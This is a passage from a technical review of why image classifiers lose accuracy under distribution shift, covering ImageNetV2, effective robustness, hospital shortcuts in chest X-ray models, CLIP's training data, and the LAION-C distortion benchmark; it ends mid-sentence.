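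For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the originals. Two of them labelled the images, a job paid students had done for the original dataset. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Online workers saw these pictures in grids of 48, with the definition of a class, and selected the ones that showed that class. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, ten for each class.

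Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Yet the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new ImageNet score from the old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Recent classifiers improved slightly more on the new images than on the old ones, with a slope of 1.11, and on CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had spent a decade tuning their classifiers to the old test images, because such tuning should have made the gains on the new images smaller than the gains on the old ones. Tuning could still have inflated all the old scores by a similar amount, which would not change the slope. Chance can't explain the loss, because the sampling error for 10,000 images is about one point. The new images must therefore differ from the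 old ones in some way that affects classifiers' accuracy.

### Clear and unclear pictures

Recht and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on an image's selection frequency, the share of workers who had selected it for its class. They built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, using different rules for choosing images. They checked all three sets by hand and removed mislabelled pictures.

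| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same frequencies as the original images (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The image selection rule alone changed accuracy by about 14 points. However, the rule didn't explain the loss on ImageNetV2, because the original images had an average selection frequency of only 0.71. By this measure, the new images should have been slightly easier.

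*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the problem was how selection frequency was measured. About ten workers judged each picture, so the measured frequency was only a rough estimate of the picture's clarity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of all workers would select a clear picture and 60% an unclear one. Suppose also that 80% of the pictures in ImageNet are clear, because its makers had already filtered it, compared with 30% in the raw Flickr pool. Among pictures that eight out of ten workers selected, 87% would then be clear in ImageNet but only 41% in the Flickr pool. Matching the two sets on measured frequency therefore brings in too many unclear Flickr pictures.

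Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per picture and got 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point accuracy loss remained unexplained. Most of the loss on ImageNetV2 is therefore associated with pictures that people also found less clear.

A simple model by Recht and colleagues shows how harder pictures could produce such regular losses. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is then

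accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, z falls by the same amount for every classifier. A fall of 0.34 reproduces the published scores closely:

| Classifier | Old images | New images, predicted | New images, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (the best method before convolutional networks) | 35.1% | 23.5% | 24.1% |
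| AlexNet | 56.5% | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.9% | 72.2% |

The model includes no cues or correlations, so a regular loss like this isn't evidence that a correlation broke. It isn't evidence against a broken correlation either, because if all these classifiers relied on the same cue to a similar degree, the cue's failure could lower their scores together.

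### Effective robustness

Because the old score predicts the new one so well, a classifier can look robust merely by being more accurate in general. In 2020, Taori, Dave and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed subtracting what the trend predicts:

effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β( acc₁(f) )

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary classifiers with the same standard accuracy typically reach. The paper illustrates the need for this comparison with two classifiers, one that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second still scores higher on the shifted test, but it loses far more accuracy.

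The ImageNetV2 line can serve as β for these two classifiers, although Taori and colleagues fitted their own baseline on a transformed scale. This line predicts 68.6% accuracy for the first and 79.7% for the second, so their effective robustness is +6.4 and −3.7 points, respectively.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some tests used unaltered images, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and video frames. Others used corruptions, repainted pictures or adversarial perturbations. Robustness to the artificial changes at best weakly predicted robustness on the unaltered images, where most techniques for improving robustness gave no effective robustness. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but several of the best classifiers gained only about one or two points from this, and one network trained on 300 million images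 gained nothing.

Effective robustness can also be misleading by itself. One test scored each classifier on its worst frame from a set of neighbouring, nearly identical video frames. Adversarially trained networks scored 6.7 points above the trend on this test, but they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than comparable networks with ordinary training. The trend predicted very low accuracy for them because they had lost so much accuracy on the starting frames.

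### When data augmentation carries over

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed the claim that artificial tests reveal little about how classifiers handle natural shifts. They collected ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50s on these renditions and on ordinary photographs of the same classes.

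| Training | Photographs | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| About ten times as many labelled images | 93.0% | 37.2% |
| Adversarial | 74.9% | 31.4% |
| Repainted photographs added | 91.1% | 41.5% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 92.0% | 46.8% |

DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through another network whose internal computations it randomly disturbs. Together with AugMix, it raised accuracy on the renditions by almost 11 points and left accuracy on photographs unchanged, so standard accuracy doesn't determine how accurate a network will be on other kinds of images. Hendrycks and colleagues also gathered 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every method that improved accuracy on the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C also improved it on these photographs.

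Their test on shopfronts had the opposite result. A ResNet-50 learned to recognise types of business from street photographs taken in North America in 2019, and classified 72.8% of new ones correctly. Its accuracy was 71.4% on photographs from an older camera system and 72.3% on photographs from 2017, but only 43.3% on photographs from France. The best augmentation raised the French figure to 44.6%, a gain hardly larger than the one on the new North American photographs.

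These results conflict with the strongest reading of Taori and colleagues' work, but both are consistent with a narrower claim that augmentation helps when it disturbs the same kind of cue as the new test does. Renditions and blur change texture and fine detail, which AugMix and DeepAugment also distort, but neither method replaces American shopfronts with French ones. The loss of accuracy on French shopfronts may come from a broken correlation between building style and type of business, or from designs absent from the training data. The experiment has no control to distinguish these explanations.

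### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked how widely the linear trend holds. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on one distribution against its accuracy on another. They rescaled both accuracies with the inverse of Φ, which makes the trends straighter.

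A straight line relating accuracy on the original test data to accuracy on the new data accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2, 99.7% on CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected test set, and 98.4% on satellite images taken in later years than the training images. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images from the same source moved it along the line but rarely off it. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, suggests that the way to improve accuracy on new data is to improve it on the original test data.

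Miller and colleagues prove that such a line appears in a simple mathematical setting where the shift moves the images in a random direction, unrelated to any classifier. When an image consists of thousands of numbers, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction that any given classifier uses, so equally accurate classifiers lose similar amounts of accuracy. A shift along a direction that some of the classifiers use can break the line, as happens when a correlation that only some of them rely on fails.

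Gaussian noise is one exception to the linear relationship between accuracy on the original test images and accuracy on shifted ones. Among CIFAR-10 classifiers, a straight line accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy under ordinary Gaussian noise. It accounted for 93% when Miller and colleagues used noise with the same covariance as the photographs, so neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in real pictures. The scatter probably arises because ordinary noise is much stronger at high frequencies than photographs are, and classifiers differ in how much they depend on those frequencies.

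The most serious exception is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and scan tissue differently. The task is to say whether a small patch contains tumour. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Their in-distribution accuracy was therefore almost no help in predicting how they would do there. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove this spread, and strong data augmentation only reduced it.

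### What an average can hide

Accuracy on a whole test set can rise with in-distribution accuracy even when accuracy on part of that test set falls. Suppose classifier B is more accurate than classifier A in-distribution, but B uses a cue that fails on half of the new images. On that half, B gets 50% right and A gets 60%. On the other half, B gets 90% right and A gets 70%. B is still more accurate overall, by 70% to 65%, so the failure of its cue can't be detected from the averages alone.

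Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such hidden subsets. They trained up to 4,200 models for each collection and recorded which new images each model classified correctly. Their program, OODSelect, then searched for a subset of a given size on which the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was as low as possible. They measured the final correlation on models that had not been used in the search.

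Salaudeen and colleagues' strongest case comes from chest X-rays. They tested models that had learned from four collections to say whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, using a fifth collection as the test. Over all 71,433 new X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar collections and accuracy on the new one was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, it was −0.60, so the models that did best on the familiar collections tended to do worst on most of the new one. Subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about 40% of the images from one Camelyon17 hospital and 25% of those from a new wildlife camera location, but only 6% of those in a test on sketches.

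A subset that stood out only by luck in such a large search would not show the same pattern on new models. The result also held, though more weakly, when the search used one family of network designs and the final measurement used another. Random subsets still showed the positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the subsets found by the search are not just collections of difficult pictures.

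It is less certain whether spurious correlations cause the reversal. OODSelect finds images on which better models do worse, but it does not identify a cue that misleads them. Differences in labelling could have the same effect. If the new hospital records an old scar as normal and the training hospitals record it as abnormal, the models that learned the training labels best will make the most "mistakes" on scars. The comparison with the hardest images is evidence against random labelling errors, but not against a consistent difference like this. Salaudeen and colleagues also write in the abstract of the conference version that the positive correlation "can be" a product of averaging, which is more cautious than the preprint's "often".

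### Pneumonia and the hospital

An earlier X-ray study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), does identify a cue. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

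They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | | 0.756 |
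| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but within each hospital it was no better than a network trained there alone.

The extra performance came from comparisons between hospitals. Of all the pneumonia cases from the two sources, 91.5% were from Mount Sinai, compared with 20.1% of the other X-rays. Suppose a rule scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and uses no other information. If each pneumonia case is paired with each of the other X-rays, the rule ranks the pneumonia case higher in 73.1% of pairs and ties in 25.2%. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.857, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured for this rule on their test images.

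To use this rule, a network has to identify which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it recognised at least 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. One of the clues was the marker that shows the patient's left or right side. This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the same information, so they varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia directly. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about equally well on new images from the two hospitals and on images from Indiana. When one had a rate of 9% and the other 1%, its score on new images from the two hospitals rose, but the improvement did not carry over to the Indiana images.

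This is good evidence of a shortcut, because only the link between hospital and disease changed. The mixed test had inflated the first score, 0.931, because the network could do better on it by recognising the hospital. The fall to 0.815 in Indiana therefore doesn't mean that the network read Indiana's X-rays worse than those it had trained on. It scored higher there than within either training hospital, although the figure is imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

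The networks trained at a single hospital also performed worse when tested across the NIH and Mount Sinai, by 0.055 and 0.085. They can't have learned a shortcut from a difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals, since each was trained at only one. They may have learned one from differences between departments within a hospital, because a network could also distinguish emergency department X-rays from inpatient ones.

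### Traces of the camera

Ordinary photographs also carry traces of their origin. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a numerical code, include information in that code about the camera and about processing such as JPEG compression, even though people can barely see the effects in the image.

Stojnić and colleagues argue that encoders learn these traces because the traces help predict an image's content. Among 40 million web images with camera data, pictures of football tended to be taken with longer lenses than pictures of building land, and pictures of birds had different exposure times from pictures of kitchens. In ImageNet, however, JPEG settings and labels are only weakly associated, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1.

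To test whether links between image processing and class labels matter, researchers recompressed all of ImageNet's training images using 22 JPEG settings. They assigned each class one setting and varied the share of its images that received it. As the link grew stronger, a ResNet-50 became less accurate on the original test images and more accurate on test images with the same link. The network also got better at detecting resizing and the make of the camera, which the researchers had not linked to the labels. In a second experiment, the camera interfered more with recognition in encoders trained on web images with stronger links between camera settings and topics.

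Traces of image processing have a modest effect on networks trained in the ordinary way. One test measures accuracy when pictures are processed the same way as reference images of the right class, and again when they are processed the same way as those of the wrong classes. For a network trained on computer-generated ImageNet pictures, the two accuracies differed by 2 points for JPEG compression and 6 points for resizing. Networks trained on real ImageNet pictures gave similar results. A change of camera should usually reduce accuracy by less, because the test makes the traces as misleading as possible.

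Making classifiers less sensitive to camera traces often improved their accuracy on out-of-distribution tests. When a ResNet-50 also trained on blurred, greyscale and recoloured images, its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. But this training also discourages the network from relying on colour and texture, which differ between drawings and photographs far more than camera traces do. Reduced sensitivity to camera traces therefore probably explains only part of the gain.

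### Three sources of loss

A natural shift can lower accuracy because a correlation the classifier relied on no longer holds, because the new images are harder or show rarer things, or because their labellers followed different rules. Each cause requires a different check.

Labelling is the easiest difference to overlook. Zech and colleagues' three sources used different methods to label pneumonia. People read the Indiana reports, a program with handwritten rules processed the NIH reports, and a program trained on a few hundred labelled reports processed the Mount Sinai reports. Some of the loss in accuracy between hospitals may therefore come from disagreement about what counts as pneumonia. Photographs present a similar problem, because many ImageNet classes have no exact definition and a classifier can learn the habits of one group of labellers. Having the same people label both test sets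 would show how much labelling contributes to the loss.

A classifier trained on neither collection can help show whether the new images are harder, because its training gives it no advantage on either. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and had them sort images from the original CIFAR-10 test set and its re-collection into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, without further training. The gap between their two scores was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but a gap remained. Miller and colleagues conclude that part of the usual loss of accuracy comes from patterns specific to the training collection and part from harder images. People do about equally well on both sets, so the new images are harder only for machines.

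Showing that a broken correlation caused an accuracy drop requires the most specific test, one that changes only the cue or its link with the label. Zech and colleagues came close to this by comparing equal and unequal pneumonia rates across hospitals. No comparable experiment exists for the 3.6 points of accuracy loss that remain unexplained on ImageNetV2.

Even with all three checks, it may not be possible to assign each loss to a single cause, because a spurious cue can make an image hard to classify. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each image a confusion score based on the probabilities that a network assigns to the classes. OOD collections contained more images with high scores, and this accounted for much of the accuracy lost on them. But an image can score high because its background is typical of another class,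 such as the sea behind something that is not a ship. One method then counts the photograph as a hard image, while another counts it as a broken correlation.

The sources can also strengthen each other. Suppose a classifier has these accuracies on cows:

| | Large in the picture | Small in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| On grass | 95% | 80% |
| On a beach | 85% | 40% |

A classifier's accuracy falls by 55 points when the test photographs change from large cows on grass to small cows on beaches. The change of background accounts for 10 of those points if a researcher makes it before shrinking the cow, and 40 if the researcher makes it afterward.

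## Models trained on web-scale data

Most of the networks in the tests so far were trained on ImageNet or a smaller dataset. Web-scale models are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images from the web, including many drawings, blurred snapshots and compressed screenshots. If such a model does well on an out-of-distribution test, it may have learned cues that also work on unfamiliar images, or the test images may resemble its training images.

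CLIP and similar models were the first to make large gains on these tests. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that ImageNet-trained networks typically lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while the original CLIP models lost only about 6. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of the smaller CLIP models scored 69.2% on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and toys. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 36.1%, although it was more accurate than this CLIP model on ImageNet itself.

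On the page announcing CLIP, OpenAI suggested that ImageNet-trained networks "cheat", like a student who studies only past exam papers. To test this, its researchers fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other test sets did not improve. The classifier had evidently learned associations between cues and labels that hold mainly in ImageNet, or perhaps just ImageNet's labelling conventions.

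OpenAI also reported that CLIP got only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits right, compared with 99.75% for people. The company took this as a sign that CLIP still does poorly on images unlike those it was trained on.

### Which part of CLIP's training matters

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the source of the images, the captions, the wording of the class names at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each image to its caption. Earlier work had largely ruled out the number of images, because changing it rarely moves a network off the accuracy trend.

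To test whether captions make CLIP robust, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one ResNet-50 on the images using this text as captions and CLIP's training method, and another using ordinary class labels. Both kinds of network followed roughly the same trend on the shifted tests, far below the original CLIP models. The captioned network scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 10.9% on ImageNet-R. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on these captions.

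The wording of the class names affected CLIP's accuracy. Some wordings also seemed to make CLIP more robust, but the gains were no larger than those from mixing random guesses into a good classifier's answers. Random guessing is equally accurate on every test, so mixing it in lifts a classifier above the trend even though it lowers the classifier's accuracy. Networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive losses also showed little or no effective robustness.

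The remaining possible explanation was the source of the images. Fang and colleagues tested this with YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. They started with a vision transformer trained on the pictures alone, then trained it to recognize ImageNet's classes using the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the same collection with all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both were more robust than ImageNet-trained networks of similar accuracy.

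Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse. Their experiments show that the choice of images matters far more for robustness than the captions, but they did not measure diversity or vary it separately. A training set could also improve robustness by containing images similar to those in the tests.

### Removing similar pictures, then whole styles

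Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) examined this possibility with LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. They measured how similar two pictures are by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. One of the tests was ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black and white sketches of ImageNet's classes. LAION contained near duplicates of 3.1% of these sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches without a close match and up to 69% of those with near duplicates.

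This doesn't prove that the close matches helped, since people may draw common objects more often and CLIP may find them easier anyway. The researchers therefore removed the matches and trained CLIP again. For a test picture t and a LAION picture x with similarity s(t, x), they removed x if

s(t, x) > the highest s(t, z) for any ImageNet training image z

The starting collection combined a deduplicated version of LAION with ImageNet's training set, about 201 million images in all. The images that remained after filtering were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's training images are. The table gives the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/32 in per cent.

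| Pictures removed from training | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| 8.3 million closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| 5.7 million closest to ImageNet-R | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| 12.4 million closest to any of six tests | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

An ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP would get only about 14% of the sketches right. Removing the training images most similar to the test sketches reduced CLIP's advantage over such a network from about 36 points to 31, so those images explain only about 15% of the advantage. However, if the test included a sketch of a dog, this procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but left many sketches of cats and chairs, from which CLIP could still learn to recognise objects without colour or texture.

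*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) removed drawings and other renditions altogether. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They counted a picture as natural if it kept fine texture, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION and at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They still made up at least 6.4% of the 2023 collection without close matches.

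They then trained CLIP models on collections of 57 million pictures each. They removed renditions from the five test sets of natural images, and natural images from the seven test sets of renditions. The table gives the models' average accuracy on each group of test sets.

| Training pictures | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
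| 41 million natural images, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most rendition tests, CLIP trained only on natural images, with no renditions, was about 0.4 times as accurate as CLIP trained on an equally large random sample. This ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so it may also hold for the much larger collections used to train most CLIP models. The natural collection also lacked ambiguous images such as collages, and their absence might have caused some of the loss, but adding 13 million clear renditions restored the accuracy.

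On the photographs in ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, however, CLIP models trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as those trained on all of LAION. CLIP's success with drawings thus comes largely from training on drawings, but its smaller accuracy losses on unusual photographs need another explanation, perhaps the variety of photographs on the web. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's gains were mostly limited to natural shifts.

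If a classifier needs to recognise drawings, adding drawings to its training data works. The drawings weaken the link between natural texture and label, which should favour cues that work in both drawings and natural images. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy, so part of what they had learned carried over. But a good score on the kinds of drawing a model trained on is no evidence that it can handle an alteration missing from its training data.

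### Six distortions that are rare on the web

Web-scale training data may also include images with noise, blur and fog. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures resembling each of ImageNet-C's four corruption categories. They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web to test web-scale models on less familiar images.

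| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Weakest to strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with part of another photograph of similar average colour | 4 × 4 to 28 × 28 tiles |
| Glitched | Moves parts of the picture sideways and shifts the colour channels apart | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short line segments that follow local edges | 224 to 60 columns |
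| Geometric shapes | Adds overlapping squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Adds small squares cut from other photographs | 100 to 1,200 squares |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid | Changes of 50 to as much as 255 brightness levels |

Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five levels to 4,368 ImageNet validation images in 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair. This produced 131,040 test images.

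The LAION-C paper gives two pieces of evidence that its distortions are new to web-scale models. The same models do much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. LAION-C is also further from LAION in Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of two image collections' representations in a trained network. The distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

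The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. An object that is mostly covered is hard to recognise, even for a network trained on many such pictures. The distance compares whole collections of pictures, so a few hundred thousand glitched ones among 400 million would hardly affect it. Li and colleagues based their glitch effect on a publicly available program, so the web probably contains some similar pictures, but they must be far rarer than blurred ones.

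### How much accuracy the distortions cost

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and two multimodal models that can answer questions about pictures, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels. Guessing would score about 6%. EVA-G had the highest average score. ViT-H is a large vision transformer trained on LAION's captioned pictures and then on ImageNet.

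| Distortion | ResNet-50 | ViT-H | ViT-H trained on the distortions | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 45.2 | 80.6 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 51.2 | 93.6 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 69.8 | 96.8 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4 | 88.2 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
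| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 64.4 | 89.8 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 24.6 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

ViT-H got 99.8% of the undistorted photographs right, so it lost about 55 percentage points on mosaics and 75 on stickers. Li and colleagues trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same distortions, to find out whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify them. This recovered 65% of the loss on mosaics, 57% on stickers, and between 83% and 90% on checkerboards, vertical lines and glitches, so most of the loss was avoidable. But the retrained network may not have used the object itself. Li and colleagues think it probably relied on cues that people would call spurious.

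Training on web-scale data doesn't guarantee a good score on LAION-C. A medium-sized vision transformer trained on the full ImageNet collection, which has about 14 million labelled pictures, averaged 47.1% accuracy over the six distortions. A CLIP transformer of about the same size, trained on LAION and then on ImageNet, averaged 36.4%. The CLIP model divides pictures into larger patches, which may explain part of the difference.

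ImageNet-C still has some use for comparing models. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, its rank correlation with LAION-C was 0.66, so the two tests put about 83% of model pairs in the same order.

### Better than people, but with different mistakes

The human results come from 19 students who each classified 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. The students had practised on other distortions and earned a bonus for high accuracy.

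The best models were far more accurate than the best person on checkerboards, geometric shapes and stickers, and about as accurate on the other three distortions. EVA02-L, for example, scored 58.2% on vertical lines, slightly above the best person, and 53.6% on mosaics, slightly below. People were still more accurate than every model when the vertical lines were strongest. A few years earlier, people had been much better than the best networks on distorted images.

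The comparison favours the models somewhat, because all 58 vision models had trained on ImageNet photographs and the test pictures also come from ImageNet. The "best person" also varies by distortion, because each student saw only two of the six.

Equal accuracy doesn't mean that people and models use the same cues. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether they fail on the same pictures, using a measure called error consistency:

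κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and pₑ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If both get 80% right, they would agree on 68% of pictures by chance, so agreement on 80% gives a κ of 0.375. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. On LAION-C, κ between models and people never exceeded about 0.45.

This figure is hard to judge by itself because only one person saw each picture, so the data can't show how consistent two people would be. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, provide that comparison for an older set of distorted images. They measured the difficulty of each distortion by how far it lowered people's accuracy, and separated out the levels at which people were only guessing. At the remaining levels, vision-language models such as CLIP were the most consistently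 human-like in their errors. But two people's mistakes generally overlapped more than a model's and a person's did. On milder distortions, several models came close to people in which wrong label they chose.

Some models still classify many LAION-C pictures correctly at the highest distortion level, where stickers and shapes hide more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that the models do this partly by using background pixels. This is plausible, because networks trained on backgrounds alone correctly classified about half of the photographs in the nine-class ImageNet-9. But a model might also recognise an object from the part that remains visible, and Li and colleagues did not test their explanation by changing the backgrounds. If they are right, part of the models' advantage over people depends on a spurious correlation between objects and backgrounds that LAION-C leaves in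 place, and that advantage would shrink on objects in unusual surroundings.

### Written words and ambiguous class names

CLIP's use of class names creates shortcuts that ordinary ImageNet networks don't have. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites CLIP's image code as a sum of a few components from a large stock. Theirs used 64 out of 30,000 components for each picture. If component j has activation aⱼ, and y is the match between the picture and a class name, removing the component lowers y by about

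aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ

The researchers searched for components that strongly affected the match but did not correspond to the class. They found hundreds of unexpected ones across several CLIP models, some of them large. Some components responded to written words in the picture. These words are a useful cue on the web, where a caption may repeat them, but a sign with the wrong word could mislead the model.

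Other components came from ambiguous or compound class names. To illustrate, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and "cabbage butterfly" contains the name of a vegetable, so a cabbage in the picture might raise the score for the butterfly. The method estimates how much a component affects CLIP's scores, not how much accuracy CLIP loses when the cue misleads it.

Dreyer and colleagues found that CLIP was less vulnerable to a dataset's spurious correlations when it classified images by class name than when they trained a linear classifier on its image codes. In a test on skin lesions, such a linear classifier relied on background features, and correcting this made it more robust. OpenAI's experiment with ImageNet's labels also suggests that using class names has this advantage.

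### Tests of newer models

On LAION-C, GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 50.2%, compared with 55.2% for the best human participants. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores are a poor guide to how current multimodal models handle scrambled images.

Vision encoders have continued to improve on the older tests. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that SigLIP 2 and PE, which were trained with web text, do better on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet than the strongest network trained on class labels. The DINOv3 model, which learned from images without text, was the most robust of the compared models on ImageNet-C. This fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that captions are not essential for robustness. But all these tests predate web-scale training, so newer models may score higher partly because they saw similar images in training.

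Two studies compare multimodal models with people on tasks other than classification. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that newer models made fewer errors of every type than older ones when describing scenes. The only type that remained significant was relying on different parts of the picture than people do. In *DistortBench* (2026), people and models had to name the distortion in a picture. People recognised the over-smoothing left by noise removal 83.3% of the time, while the models averaged 26.2%. A model can fail to name a distortion and still recognise the object, so this result shows a difference in perception but not a loss of classification accuracy.

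Synthetic corruptions can still help predict failures on images captured by a real camera. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and on new photographs of those pictures shown on a screen or printed. For each original picture that a classifier labeled correctly, they averaged the probability it gave the correct label under nine synthetic corruptions at two severities. They then selected the 20% of these pictures with the lowest averages.

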